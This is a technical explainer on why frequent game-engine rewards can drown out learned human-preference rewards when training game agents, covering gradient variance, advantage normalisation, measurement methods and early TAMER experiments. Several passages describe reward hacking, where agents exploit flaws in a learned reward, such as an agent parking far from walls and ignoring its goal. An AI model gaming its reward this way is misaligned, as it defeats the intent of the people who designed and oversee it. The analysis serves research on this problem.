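# Why frequent game-engine rewards drown out human preferences in agent training, and what can be done

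## What does it mean to train a game agent on engine rewards and human preferences together?

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. In a combat game, the engine (the program that runs the game) already tracks every hit and death, so a developer can easily reward the agent for dealing damage and penalise it for dying. The developer may also want the agent to fight in a way that people judge natural and fair, which the engine doesn't measure. The developer can instead ask people to compare recordings of play, fit a model to their answers and use the model's output as a second reward. The agent then learns from both rewards at once, and if they differ enough in size or frequency, one can have almost no effect on what the agent learns.

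*Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026) lists all the engine rewards and penalties for one such agent, which fights robot animals in the commercial game *Horizon Forbidden West*. The agent earns 0.03 for each point of damage it deals. It loses 500 for dying or leaving the combat area, 0.5 for having the weapon menu open, up to about 2 for letting the enemy go off screen, and a few hundredths of a point for jerky use of the right joystick. The toughest enemy has 7,500 points of health, so killing it earns about 225 in damage reward, less than half the penalty for a single death.

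*FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark built on five fighting games, uses a simpler reward formula of damage dealt minus damage taken, plus a bonus or penalty at the end of the match. A weight on the damage dealt controls how aggressive the agent becomes; its default is 3 in *Street Fighter II* and 1 in *Street Fighter III*. Engine rewards can therefore also shape how an agent plays, but only along dimensions that the engine measures.

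### How an agent learns from rewards

The agent chooses its actions using a policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action a in situation s. In practice the policy is a neural network, and the *Horizon* agent's network picks controller inputs about five times a second. An episode is one complete run of the task. In *Horizon*, an episode is a single fight, which ends with a win, a death, an exit from the combat area or the 4,500th step. At each step t the agent receives a reward rₜ.

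An action often matters for what happens later, so the learning algorithm looks at the return, the sum of rewards from a given step onward:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, for example, an agent that lands a hit for 200 damage now and dies 100 steps later gets 6 from the hit and −500 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about −183, from the death. Its return is about −177, ignoring any rewards in between.

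Whether −177 is bad depends on the situation. An agent that is already cornered by a strong enemy may have little better to hope for. The value function records that expectation,

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s],

where E denotes an average over the ways in which play could continue. A second network, or a separate output of the policy network, learns to predict it. The advantage is the difference between what happened and what the value function predicted:

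Aₜ = Gₜ − V(sₜ)

If the value function had predicted −150 in the example, the advantage would be −27, and the agent should become less inclined to repeat what it did. The policy gradient turns this into a change in the network's parameters:

∇J = E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here J is the expected return, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more probable. The advantage, Aₜ, sets how far to move along that direction and whether to move forwards or backwards. Some algorithms, including the one behind the *Horizon* agent, follow the gradient of a network that scores actions directly, but they also use a single estimate of future reward to update the policy. If a developer adds the rewards for hits, deaths and human approval together beforehand, they all enter the formula through the single number Aₜ, and their separate contributions can't be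 recovered from it.

### How comparisons become a reward

People generally find it easier to compare two examples of play than to score them on a numerical scale, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues built the procedure that later work on games has mostly followed. They gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then showed them pairs of clips of the agent's play, each one to two seconds long. The contractors chose the better clip, called a tie or declared the pair incomparable, taking three to five seconds per pair on average.

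A neural network, the reward model, then assigns a score hₜ to every step of play. Let H₁ be the sum of these scores over one clip and H₂ the sum over the other. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons from 1952, links the sums to the human choice:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(H₁) / [exp(H₁) + exp(H₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(H₂ − H₁)]

Equal sums give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy, a standard measure of the gap between the predicted probabilities and the recorded choices. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

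The formula depends only on the difference H₁ − H₂, which causes problems when hₜ is used as a reward. Adding the same constant to every step does not change the predictions for two clips of equal length. In a fight of variable length, however, a positive constant encourages the agent to prolong the fight and a negative one encourages it to end the fight early. The size of the scores is also only loosely determined. When the recorded choices are perfectly consistent, the fit keeps improving as the scores grow. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao et al., 2024), which used the team combat game *Bleeding Edge*, had to penalise large scores to keep the best and worst runs from receiving extreme values. Experimenters usually rescale a learned reward before they use it. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike et al., 2018) set its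 standard deviation to 0.05, a value found by trial, and described deep reinforcement learning as very sensitive to the scale of rewards.

### The mixed objective

The usual way to combine the two sources is to add them at every step:

rₜ = eₜ + λhₜ

Here eₜ is the engine reward, hₜ the preference reward and λ the weight on the preference reward. The agent maximises the expected return computed from this sum. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for a simulated off-road robot, with a reward model fitted to 350 human queries and λ set to 0.1 or 0.2. Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning*, a 2021 post about game agents, puts a weight on each reward instead. The two forms are equivalent for finding the best policy, because multiplying the whole sum by a positive constant does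 not change which behaviour earns the most.

Researchers in several fields give nearly the same reason for adding two rewards together, which is that one covers what the agent should achieve and the other covers how it should do so. Nayak and colleagues make this argument for robots. *AMP* (2021), a method for animating simulated characters, applies it to movement, and *Generating Personas for Games with Multimodal Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) extends that method to playstyles such as aggressive or passive. AMP and its extension learn the style reward from demonstrations rather than comparisons, but they also combine it with the task reward in a weighted sum.

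An engine reward alone tends to leave an agent's style of play to chance. In *Assessing Video Game Balance using Autonomous Agents* (2023), the trained agent jumped and attacked constantly, whether or not an enemy was near, and kept doing so after the researchers added a penalty for it. Strong play can also be unwelcome. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) argues that unbeatable opponents destroy players' enjoyment, and that studios want fair competition and control over how an agent behaves.

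A developer can sometimes write the style into the engine reward. Capobianco and colleagues wrote 18 style rewards by hand, for things like fighting with a particular weapon or with traps, and their agent generally followed them well. When asked to fight hand to hand, it dealt 90% of its damage that way and still won 83% of its battles. Hand-written rewards suit these styles because the engine can count damage by type. It has no such count for "stealthy" or "boisterous", the examples that Microsoft Research uses. When Microsoft's researchers tried to stop an agent from scraping along walls by penalising closeness to them, too heavy a penalty sent the agent on an unnaturally wide path. They then had a person in the designer's role choose between clips, and 50 comparisons were enough to get the movement they wanted in that simple navigation task.

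In principle, an agent can also be trained without the engine reward, as Christiano and colleagues did when they trained agents to play Atari games from comparisons alone. But comparisons carry little information. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that they provide only a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time, and their agents made no progress from preferences alone in two hard-to-explore games, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. An engine that already counts damage gives the agent a precise account of the task without using any of that time, so the human judgements can go towards the qualities that the engine cannot measure.

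The weight λ is hard to interpret without knowing the scales of the two rewards it balances. Suppose the *Horizon* agent had a preference reward with a standard deviation of 0.05, the value Ibarz and colleagues chose, and λ were 1. An agent that played one standard deviation better than average at every step of the longest possible fight would gain 225 points before discounting, less than half the 500 it would lose by dying once.

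### Three meanings of "sparse"

Researchers often call preference rewards sparse, and they may mean any of three conditions, which have different causes and need not occur together.

A reward model trained on few human labels can still give a reward at every step, because once fitted it needs no person to run it. The largest labelling schedule in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments had 6,800 comparisons, each between two clips of 25 steps. Those clips cover at most 340,000 steps, under 1% of the 50 million on which each agent trained, yet the reward model scored all 50 million. Having fewer labels does make the reward less trustworthy, especially in situations unlike those that people judged.

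Rewards may arrive at only a few steps. Jelley and colleagues had their reward model give each run a single score after it ended. Their agent had to reach a chosen launch pad, which takes a good player around ten seconds, and it acted ten times a second, so roughly a hundred decisions shared one score. They used that score as the return for every decision, without trying to work out which ones had helped. Engine rewards can also be sparse. The *Horizon* agent's death penalty arrives at most once per fight, though it is large, at 500 points.

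Finally, the total may hardly vary from one episode to the next. If a reward is the same in every episode, the value function learns to predict it and the advantage shrinks to zero, so the agent learns nothing from it, however often it arrives. In Jelley and colleagues' game, an agent acting at random never reached any launch pad, so a score for reaching the right one would have been the same in practically every episode. They started instead from an agent that had learned by imitating human players. A similar problem arises while reward models are being fitted. Christiano and colleagues ran some tests in which a program compared pairs of clips in place of a person, using the game's true score. In Atari games with infrequent points, both clips often scored zero, and the program had to declare a tie. They judged such ties still informative provided that they did not become too common.

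Unless stated otherwise, a dense reward gives information at most steps, and a sparse reward does so only rarely. A preference model that scores every step but gives nearly all play the same score teaches the agent very little, even though it looks dense in a log file.

### Swamping and reward hacking

Swamping occurs when one reward determines nearly all of the policy's updates and another has almost no effect, even though the second reward may be accurate. In reward hacking, the agent pursues a reward but gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in it. Ibarz and colleagues report hacking of learned rewards in agents that received no game score, so the problem there was the learned reward and not swamping by an engine reward.

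Either reward in a mixed objective can drown out the other. Some of the *Horizon* agent's hand-written styles give 1,000 points, before the style's own weight is applied, for each part shot off an enemy. The weakest enemy has 95 points of health, so killing it gives less than 3 points of damage reward. The agent never lost to this enemy, but it ran out of time in 57 of 1,140 battles. Capobianco and colleagues attribute these timeouts to the agent chasing the enemy around in search of the perfect shot. The effect was mild, since the agent still won the other 95% of the battles.

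The two failures can also occur together, and the terms for them are then used loosely. Microsoft Research describes an agent that was supposed to reach a goal while keeping away from walls. Instead, it went to the point farthest from any wall and ignored the goal. The post calls this reward hacking. The style reward was flawed because it was highest at a spot where no designer would want the agent to stay, but it also outweighed the reward for reaching the goal. With a smaller style weight, the agent could have pursued the goal even though the flaw remained.

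Training records help distinguish swamping from hacking. Under swamping, the neglected reward stays roughly flat while the other climbs. If the agent is hacking a reward, that reward climbs while people watching the agent like its behavior less and less. The agent that kept jumping and attacking despite a penalty would fit swamping if the penalty was small compared with the reward for kills, but an agent that had learned badly could behave the same way.

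A developer can raise λ when the engine reward swamps the preference reward, but a larger λ also gives the agent more reason to seek out the reward model's errors. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons throughout training kept the agent from exploiting such errors, but this works only if people are still available to judge the agent's new behavior.

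## Why does the engine signal take over the gradient?

A reward's influence over an agent depends on how much its return changes when the agent acts differently. The engine return usually changes far more than the preference return, so setting λ to 1 does not give the two rewards equal influence. The policy gradient shows this because it splits into one part for each reward.

### One gradient per reward

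The agent maximises the return of eₜ + λhₜ, which equals the engine return plus λ times the preference return. Expected returns add up in the same way, and therefore so do the advantages:

Aₜ = Aₜᵉ + λAₜʰ

Putting this into the policy gradient formula gives

∇J = gₑ + λgₕ

where gₑ = E[Σₜ Aₜᵉ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)], and gₕ is the same expression with Aₜʰ in place of Aₜᵉ. A developer who records the rewards separately can calculate both parts. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, do this for simulated robots trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. Several of their tasks have ten or more reward terms, and each term gets its own return, advantage and gradient.

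The direction ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) averages to zero over the agent's choices in any situation, because making one action more likely makes the others less likely. The engine part of the gradient therefore equals a sum of covariances, which measure how far two quantities rise and fall together:

gₑ = Σₜ Cov(Gₜᵉ, ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ))

This formula does not depend on the average size of the return. A game that awards 1,000 points per episode whatever the agent does contributes nothing to gₑ, while a game that awards 5 points for taking the left-hand door and none for the right-hand one does contribute. Luck also cancels out on average, but in any finite batch of episodes some actions will coincide with lucky scores, and the estimated gradient will partly reflect that luck.

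Many engines give a small fixed reward, called a tick, at every step. If the tick is 0.1 and every episode lasts 1,000 steps, the return from the tick is 0.1 times the number of steps left. A value function that takes the time into account predicts this exactly, so subtracting its prediction removes the tick from the gradient. If the agent can die, however, the tick rewards staying alive, and an agent that survives all 1,000 steps collects 60 more than one that dies at step 400. If winning ends the episode, the tick also rewards the agent for delaying the win.

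Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their experiments for a related reason. If an episode ends when a robot falls over, the ending gives the agent information about the task, and they wanted human comparisons to be the agent's only guidance. In the robot tasks they replaced early endings with a penalty, and in Atari games they hid lost lives and game endings from the agent. A developer who keeps the endings has to account for every reward that accumulates over time.

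### An example with 1,000 steps

Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the agent scores a point at each step with probability 0.3, independently of the other steps. At the end, a preference model gives the whole episode +1 or −1 with equal probability, and λ is 1. The total points per episode have a variance of 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 210, while the preference reward has a variance of 1. If the two are uncorrelated, the total variance is 211, and the preference reward contributes about 0.5% of it.

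Standard implementations of PPO then divide all the advantages in a batch by their standard deviation, as Munn and colleagues note. In this example the standard deviation is about 14.5, so the gap of 2 between a liked and a disliked episode shrinks to about 0.14, while scoring 15 points more than usual adds about 1 to the advantage.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove a general version of this result. They study Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm used mainly for language models, which scores each response against other responses to the same prompt. GRPO also adds the rewards first and divides by the standard deviation of the sum. For a large group of responses, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

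Corr(Rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σσᵢ)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is the standard deviation of the total reward, and Xᵢ is the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards. When the rewards are uncorrelated, Xᵢ is zero and the correlation is σᵢ/σ. In the example, this is about 0.998 for the points and 0.07 for the preference, so the advantages barely distinguish liked episodes from disliked ones.

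These figures leave out discounting. With γ = 0.99, the return at the first step includes a reward from step 1,000 multiplied by 0.99⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.00004. Discounting also reduces the spread of the points, but only to about 3.2, because points that arrive soon still count almost in full. The table compares the two spreads at different moments in the episode.

| Steps left | Spread of points ÷ spread of preference, no discount | The same ratio with γ = 0.99 |
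|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.5 | about 75,000 |
| 500 | 10.2 | about 490 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The preference signal has a larger spread than the engine signal only in the last four steps, when the agent can hardly change what people will think of the episode. In the discounted version, a liked and a disliked ending differ by less than 0.0001 at the first step, so an opening move that immediately gains an extra 0.0001 points would look better than one that turned a disliked episode into a liked one. Jelley and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every decision the full score of the run.

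The imbalance in the example depends heavily on the preference arriving only once. If the preference model scored every step instead, with a standard deviation of 0.05, an agent whose style was one standard deviation better throughout would gain 50 over the episode, more than three times the spread of the points. The gain is this large because a lasting difference in style adds up, whereas random fluctuations of the same size would mostly cancel, giving a total with a standard deviation of only about 1.6.

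### Wrong objective or lost signal

A 0.5% share of the variance does not prove that the agent will neglect the preference. The points may vary because of how the agent plays or because of luck, and each cause leads to a different failure.

Suppose the agent can play in a frantic style, which people dislike, or a natural style, which they like. The frantic style scores with probability 0.30 per step and the natural one with probability 0.28. Frantic play then earns 300 − 1 = 299 on average, and natural play earns 280 + 1 = 281. An agent that learns to play frantically has correctly maximised the weighted sum, so the objective is wrong. More episodes or a better value function would only make the agent learn frantic play more reliably. The developer has to change the objective, either by raising λ above 10 or by giving up the weighted sum.

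Ibarz and colleagues saw an agent settle on the wrong behaviour for a similar reason in the submarine game *Seaquest*. The agent never learned to resurface, so its games ended early. They had added a small penalty for the end of a game, but the agent could earn more than that by using the extra time to shoot enemies. It scored about 500 points, against 12,400 for the same algorithm trained on the game's own score. The agent also learned from expert demonstrations, but its reward came only from program-generated comparisons, so the imbalance was between two parts of one learned reward. The comparisons also did not show how much more valuable it was to bring divers to the surface than to shoot enemies.

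Now suppose that both styles score with probability 0.30. Natural play earns 301 on average and frantic play 299, so the weighted sum favours the style that people like. But the agent has to detect this difference of 2 among scores that have a standard deviation of 14.5 due to luck. It would need 420 episodes in each style to estimate the difference with a standard error of 1. Without the points, one episode in each would be enough. If the agent updates its policy after every few dozen episodes, luck, rather than the preference signal, will determine the direction of most updates.

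Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, measured this kind of loss. Their agent searched a small maze for a coloured square, spent 30 seconds collecting apples in another room, and then had to pick the matching square from four. Searching for the square cost the agent no apples, so the best policy would do both. For tasks with this structure and no discounting, they derived an approximate signal-to-noise ratio for what the agent learns about the search:

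SNR ≈ ‖E[ĝ]‖² / (Var[R] × C + V₀)

The numerator is the squared length of the expected gradient. In the denominator, R is the total reward from the apples, C is a factor that does not depend on reward, and V₀ is the variance the gradient would have without the apple phase. When the variance of the apple reward is large, the ratio falls in inverse proportion to it.

The experimental results matched the formula. When apples were worth nothing, agents with a discount factor close to 1 learned to look for the square. With a random number of apples worth one point each, they learned more slowly. With apples worth five points each and a reward variance of 630, the standard agents failed to learn the search. Hung and colleagues also raised the variance of the apple reward while keeping its average fixed, and performance again collapsed, which rules out average size as the cause. A modified agent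 that used its memory to carry the value of the final choice back to the search did learn the task with five-point apples. The experiments did not involve human preferences, but the formula applies regardless of where the delayed reward comes from.

Ichihara and colleagues found a similar problem in a much simpler test, in which a policy chose among 50 options and received three rewards for each choice. The rewards had noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and a tenth of the first was subtracted from the second. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all. The researchers describe this as the algorithm optimising one reward at the expense of others. But by their definitions, all three rewards are highest on average for the same option, so the problem seems to be lost signal rather than a trade-off.

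Conflicting gradients, like noise, can keep an agent from a policy that its objective favours. Munn and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with rewards for running and bonuses for style, such as long strides or a low hip height. Plain PPO typically learned to run and ignored the style. They then changed the update so that when two rewards' gradients conflicted, it removed the opposing part before adding them. Total reward rose by about 80% on average, measured against the midpoint of the old and new scores, and some robots learned a fast, low run with long strides. Since the total rose, the summed rewards must already have favoured the stylised run over what plain PPO had learned.

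Raising λ can help with either failure, so if it works, the developer still does not know which one the agent had. In the lost-signal example, a λ of 10 cuts the episodes needed in each style from 420 to about 4, because the number falls with the square of λ. A larger λ may also increase the agent's exposure to the reward model's errors. Larger batches are a safer remedy for lost signal, though they do not correct a wrong objective. Hung and colleagues note that the signal-to-noise ratio grows in proportion to batch size when the samples are independent.

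A developer who has an agent that people like, perhaps from a run with a very large λ, can test whether the objective is wrong by comparing that agent with the one people dislike under the original weighted sum. If the agent people like scores lower, the objective is wrong. If it scores higher, the objective was adequate and the learning algorithm failed to reach the better policy.

### What makes the imbalance worse

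Most agents judge an action by adding up the next few steps of reward and using the value function to estimate the rest, which removes much of the noise from later luck. The preference reward at the end of an episode can then affect early actions only through the value function's predictions. When a single value network predicts the sum of both returns, learning to predict the preference return does little to reduce its error. In the 1,000-step example, leaving the preference out altogether would add at most 1 to a squared error of about 210.

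A robot experiment in *RobotKeyframing*, by Zargarbashi, Cheng and colleagues (2024), suggests that this matters in practice. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach given positions or poses at given times, while rewarding natural movement at every step. The task reward was therefore sparse and the style reward dense, the reverse of the usual arrangement in games. They tuned the weights for targets 25 to 50 steps away, then kept those weights for targets 50 to 75 and 75 to 100 steps away. Learning slowed markedly for the more distant targets when they used one value network, but stayed about as fast when they used a separate one for each group of rewards.

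But Zargarbashi and colleagues changed two things at once, because they also divided each group's advantages by that group's own standard deviation. Munn and colleagues tested separate predictions without separate scaling. They gave the value network one output, or head, per reward and scaled the advantages so that their relative sizes stayed the same. Reward rose by only 2.1% on average over 13 standard robot tasks, with gains on seven of them, and fell by 12% on the tasks with added objectives. The two studies used different tasks, but comparing them suggests that the scaling mattered more. Robotics researchers have continued to combine separate predictions with separate scaling. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) uses a separate value network for the footstep-timing reward because that reward is relatively sparse, and *GUIDE* (2026) separates dense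 progress rewards from sparse task rewards in the same way.

Dividing all advantages by a joint standard deviation leaves the relative weights of the rewards unchanged, but it makes the preference's absolute effect on the policy depend on the spread of the points. In a three-reward example in *CorrGRPO* (2026), one reward, with a variance of 14.17, supplies 91% of the total that sets the divisor. If a new weapon doubled the spread of the points, the effect of the preference would fall by half, even with λ unchanged. If the agent later scored so consistently that the spread fell to 1, the gap between liked and disliked episodes would grow tenfold, from 0.14 to 1.4.

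The preference reward also causes problems, because comparisons don't determine its scale or offset. Ibarz and colleagues therefore rescaled it every 100,000 steps and set its mean to zero over the labelled clips. This keeps the meaning of λ stable as the reward model learns from new comparisons, but the mean can still differ from zero on the agent's current play. An agent that plays better than most of the labelled clips would receive a positive average reward per step, which would act as a tick in episodes of variable length.

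Comparisons also convey little about how much better one clip is than another. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a choice between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as a choice between 10 and 100. The reward model can learn that the second difference is larger only if it is also trained on pairs with values in between. An engine reward records such differences exactly. A person may consider one act of unfair play far worse than ten clumsy moves, but the fitted reward may treat them as similar. The engine reward will then more easily outweigh the penalty for unfair play.

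Mistakes by the people who compare clips weaken the preference further. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, people chose the wrong clip 5% to 10% of the time. Suppose careful raters would prefer one clip to another 99% of the time, a lead of about 4.6 under the Bradley–Terry model. If raters reverse their answer in 10% of cases, the recorded share falls to about 89% and the fitted lead to about 2.1. The allowance for random answers described earlier corrects part of this. Rescaling the reward restores its spread but also enlarges the errors. Ibarz and colleagues found that mistakes at these rates did little harm in most games but considerable harm in *Montezuma's Revenge*, though their agents had no engine reward competing with the learned one.

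### Why Adam does not restore the balance

Most deep learning projects use Adam or a similar adaptive optimiser, an algorithm that chooses how much to change each parameter. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Multiplying every reward by 100 therefore has little effect on the size of the policy's steps, but Adam does not even out differences between rewards.

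Adam can't correct the imbalance between the two rewards, because it receives the gradient only after their contributions have been added together. Suppose the engine reward contributes +14.5 to a parameter's gradient at every update and the preference reward contributes −1. Adam receives a steady gradient of 13.5, divides it by 13.5 and takes a full step in the engine reward's direction. If the preference reward's contribution were ten times smaller, the step would be the same.

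Adam doesn't restore the preference signal either. Suppose the engine's part of the gradient averages zero with a standard deviation of 14.5, while the preference contributes a steady 1. Adam divides by the root of the average squared gradient, which is again about 14.5, so the preference moves the parameter by only about 7% of a full step per update, amid much larger random movements. Adam would help if the two rewards acted on different parameters, since it scales each parameter separately, but in an ordinary policy network they act on the same ones.

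Ibarz and colleagues reported that their agent was sensitive to reward scale even though they trained it with Adam. The agent learned values rather than following a policy gradient, so its sensitivity may have had other causes as well. Clipping the length of the combined gradient, another common safeguard, has the same limitation as Adam because it shortens both parts by the same factor.

### How to measure swamping

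A developer can start by recording the two rewards separately and training a value head for each, even if the agent still learns from the sum. The standard deviations of Aₜᵉ and λAₜʰ over a batch then show how much each reward contributes to the spread of the advantages. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related quantity called advantage energy, the sum of a reward's squared advantages over a batch. It reports that late in language-model training, one reward had less than 4% as much advantage energy as another. At the first step of the undiscounted 1,000-step example, the ratio would be 1 to 210.

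A large ratio suggests a problem but doesn't confirm it, because the spread of an advantage is partly due to chance. The gradients gₑ and λgₕ are more informative. Their lengths show how strongly each reward pushes on the policy, and the angle between them shows whether they push it in similar directions. When the angle is less than 90 degrees, a small step that improves one reward also tends to improve the other. When it is more than 90 degrees, the gradients conflict, and a much longer gₑ will move the policy away from what people prefer.

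Munn and colleagues counted the pairs of rewards that conflicted in this sense during training. The average ranged from 0.15 in a simple quadcopter task to about 31 in a humanoid task with many reward terms. Their modified update generally helped more on tasks with more conflicts (rank correlation 0.74 across the 13 standard tasks). The count treats a tiny opposing gradient the same as a large one, so a developer looking for swamping needs to measure the gradients' lengths as well. Both measurements take extra computing time. The full method, which also resolves the conflicts, lengthened each training iteration by up to 54%, but the slowest cases had many more than two rewards.

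Gradients from a single batch contain the same noise that hides the preference from the agent. Averaging the engine gradient gₑ and the human-preference gradient gₕ separately over many batches, with the policy held fixed, shows whether the rewards conflict or noise is hiding the preference. If gₑ stays large and still opposes gₕ, the rewards push the agent in conflicting directions, and the weighted sum favors the engine's direction. If gₑ mostly averages away while gₕ persists, the preference signal was present but too weak for the agent to follow at its usual batch size. Neither result applies to all of training, because an agent can reach a point where small changes in style lower its score even though a larger change would not.

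To test whether people would notice a difference in the finished agent, which none of these measurements shows, the developer needs a control run with λ = 0 and everything else unchanged, ideally repeated with several random seeds. People who did not supply the training comparisons then watch pairs of clips, one from each kind of agent, without knowing which is which. If they choose the agent trained with the preference reward about half the time, that reward had no visible effect. With 100 independent comparisons, a 60% preference is two standard errors above chance, but a 55% preference would need 400 comparisons to be that far above it.

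The reward model can't replace these judges. If the agent has learned to exploit its errors, the model's scores will show a large improvement that people don't see. Total reward can't replace them either, because it can rise while the agent's style stays the same. Munn et al. and Zargarbashi et al. nevertheless both rely on reward to compare their training methods. A third run, trained on the preference reward alone, helps to explain a null result. If people like that agent's style but can't tell the mixed agent from the control, the preference reward was learnable and the engine reward drowned it out. If they dislike that agent's style too, the reward model may be at fault, or the agent may have needed the engine reward to learn the game at all.

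## What did the first experiments that combined human feedback with a task reward find?

Researchers were combining human feedback with task rewards several years before reward models based on comparisons became common in deep reinforcement learning. A person watched the agent and signalled approval or disapproval. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) tested eight ways of using such signals alongside the "MDP reward", the paper's term for the reward that the task's program computes. The feedback helped most when it influenced the agent's choice of actions without changing its learned values. But Knox and Stone judged every method by the task reward and wanted the human influence to fade as training went on.

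### How TAMER learns from approval

The feedback came through TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone introduced in *TAMER* (2008). A trainer presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent fits a model, h(s, a), that predicts how much approval action a would receive in situation s, and it takes the action with the highest prediction. After each key press, the agent adjusts the model to bring its prediction closer to the trainer's signal. When the trainer presses nothing, the model doesn't change, because the trainer may have looked away or may already be satisfied.

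A TAMER agent does not add up future approval as an ordinary reinforcement learner adds up rewards, because Knox and Stone assume that trainers already consider an action's later consequences when they judge it. Approval therefore resembles a long-term value more than a reward for a single step. Trainers also need time to react, so in a task with an action about every 150 milliseconds, Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, spread the credit for each key press over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

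TAMER agents learned quickly but soon stopped improving. In Tetris, nine trainers got their agents to clear about 66 lines per game by the third game, and most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth. The best algorithms that learned without a human trainer eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games and made no progress in the first hundred. Knox and Stone wanted to combine TAMER's fast start with the higher final scores of these algorithms.

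### Eight ways to add approval to a task reward

The 2010 study used Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out of a valley. The program gives a reward of −1 at every step until the car reaches the top. This reward is frequent but always the same, so the agent can't learn from it which actions help until the car has reached the top at least once. Human approval is informative from the start, though people make mistakes. In a combat game, the engine's reward is often the more informative signal early on, because the engine can score every hit, while a person's judgement of style may come rarely or late.

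The learning algorithm, Sarsa, estimates an action value, Q(s, a), which is the return to expect from taking action a in situation s and then following the current policy. After each step it moves Q(s, a) towards

e + γQ(s′, a′)

where e is the task reward just received, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q. Human feedback can therefore enter through the update of Q, through the choice of action, or through both. Four of the eight methods beat Sarsa alone on both total and final reward. The table gives their rules, with λ as the weight on predicted approval.

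| Method | Rule | Changes the update of Q? | Changes the choice of action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Learn from e + λh instead of e | Yes | Only through Q |
| Q augmentation | Use Q + λh wherever the algorithm uses Q | Yes | Yes |
| Action biasing | Take the action with the highest Q + λh, but update Q from e alone | No | Yes |
| Control sharing | With probability λ (at most 1), take the action with the highest h; otherwise choose by Q | No | Yes |

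Of the other four methods, one gave the agent predicted approval as an extra input, one trained Q to match that prediction before reinforcement learning began, and one added "do what the TAMER agent would do" to the list of actions. The last turned predicted approval into a potential-based reward, which depends only on how the situation changes.

Knox and Stone required the human influence to recede so that the best policy under the task reward would remain the best policy overall. For reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing, they multiplied the weight by 0.98 at the end of each episode, so that after n episodes

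λₙ = λ₀ × 0.98ⁿ

The weight halves about every 34 episodes. It falls to 13% of its starting value after 100 episodes and 0.03% after 400. Q augmentation kept a constant weight.

They took two approval models from the earlier training sessions, a typical one and the best of 19, both with outputs between −1 and +1. They ran each method at least 30 times for 500 episodes and reported its results at the best of four to six weights, all powers of ten. Action biasing earned the most total reward with both models, and control sharing came second. When they ran Sarsa alone for 1,000 episodes, it still scored lower than almost all the combinations that had beaten its final performance after 500. For the methods with a decaying weight, this suggests that temporary guidance can lead an agent to a policy that Sarsa alone does not find in twice as many episodes.

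The guidance could also backfire. When Knox and Stone started all the action values at 0, every action the agent tried lost value, since returns in Mountain Car are negative. The agent tried the trainer's favoured actions first, so they soon looked worse than actions it had never tried. Starting the values at about −120, roughly the score of a decent run, mostly solved this, because good actions then gained value when the agent took them.

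### The 2012 follow-up

In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone tested the four successful methods again on Mountain Car and a second problem, cart pole. In cart pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it and earns +1 for each step the pole stays up. To count as fully successful, a method had to beat both Sarsa alone and the approval model alone, on total reward and on reward at the end of the run.

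Action biasing and control sharing met all four conditions on both Mountain Car and cart pole, and neither clearly outperformed the other. Q augmentation met them on cart pole but earned significantly less than either. Reward shaping came last. It improved on Sarsa in Mountain Car, but on cart pole it made no significant difference on either measure, even at the best weight tested.

The 2010 study had reported each method only at its best weight, which a developer would not know in advance. The 2012 follow-up therefore varied the weight, λ, widely and compared the methods on their results at the worst weight, the range of weights that helped, and whether any one weight worked on both problems. The ranking was the same, with the two methods that affect only action choice first, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping.

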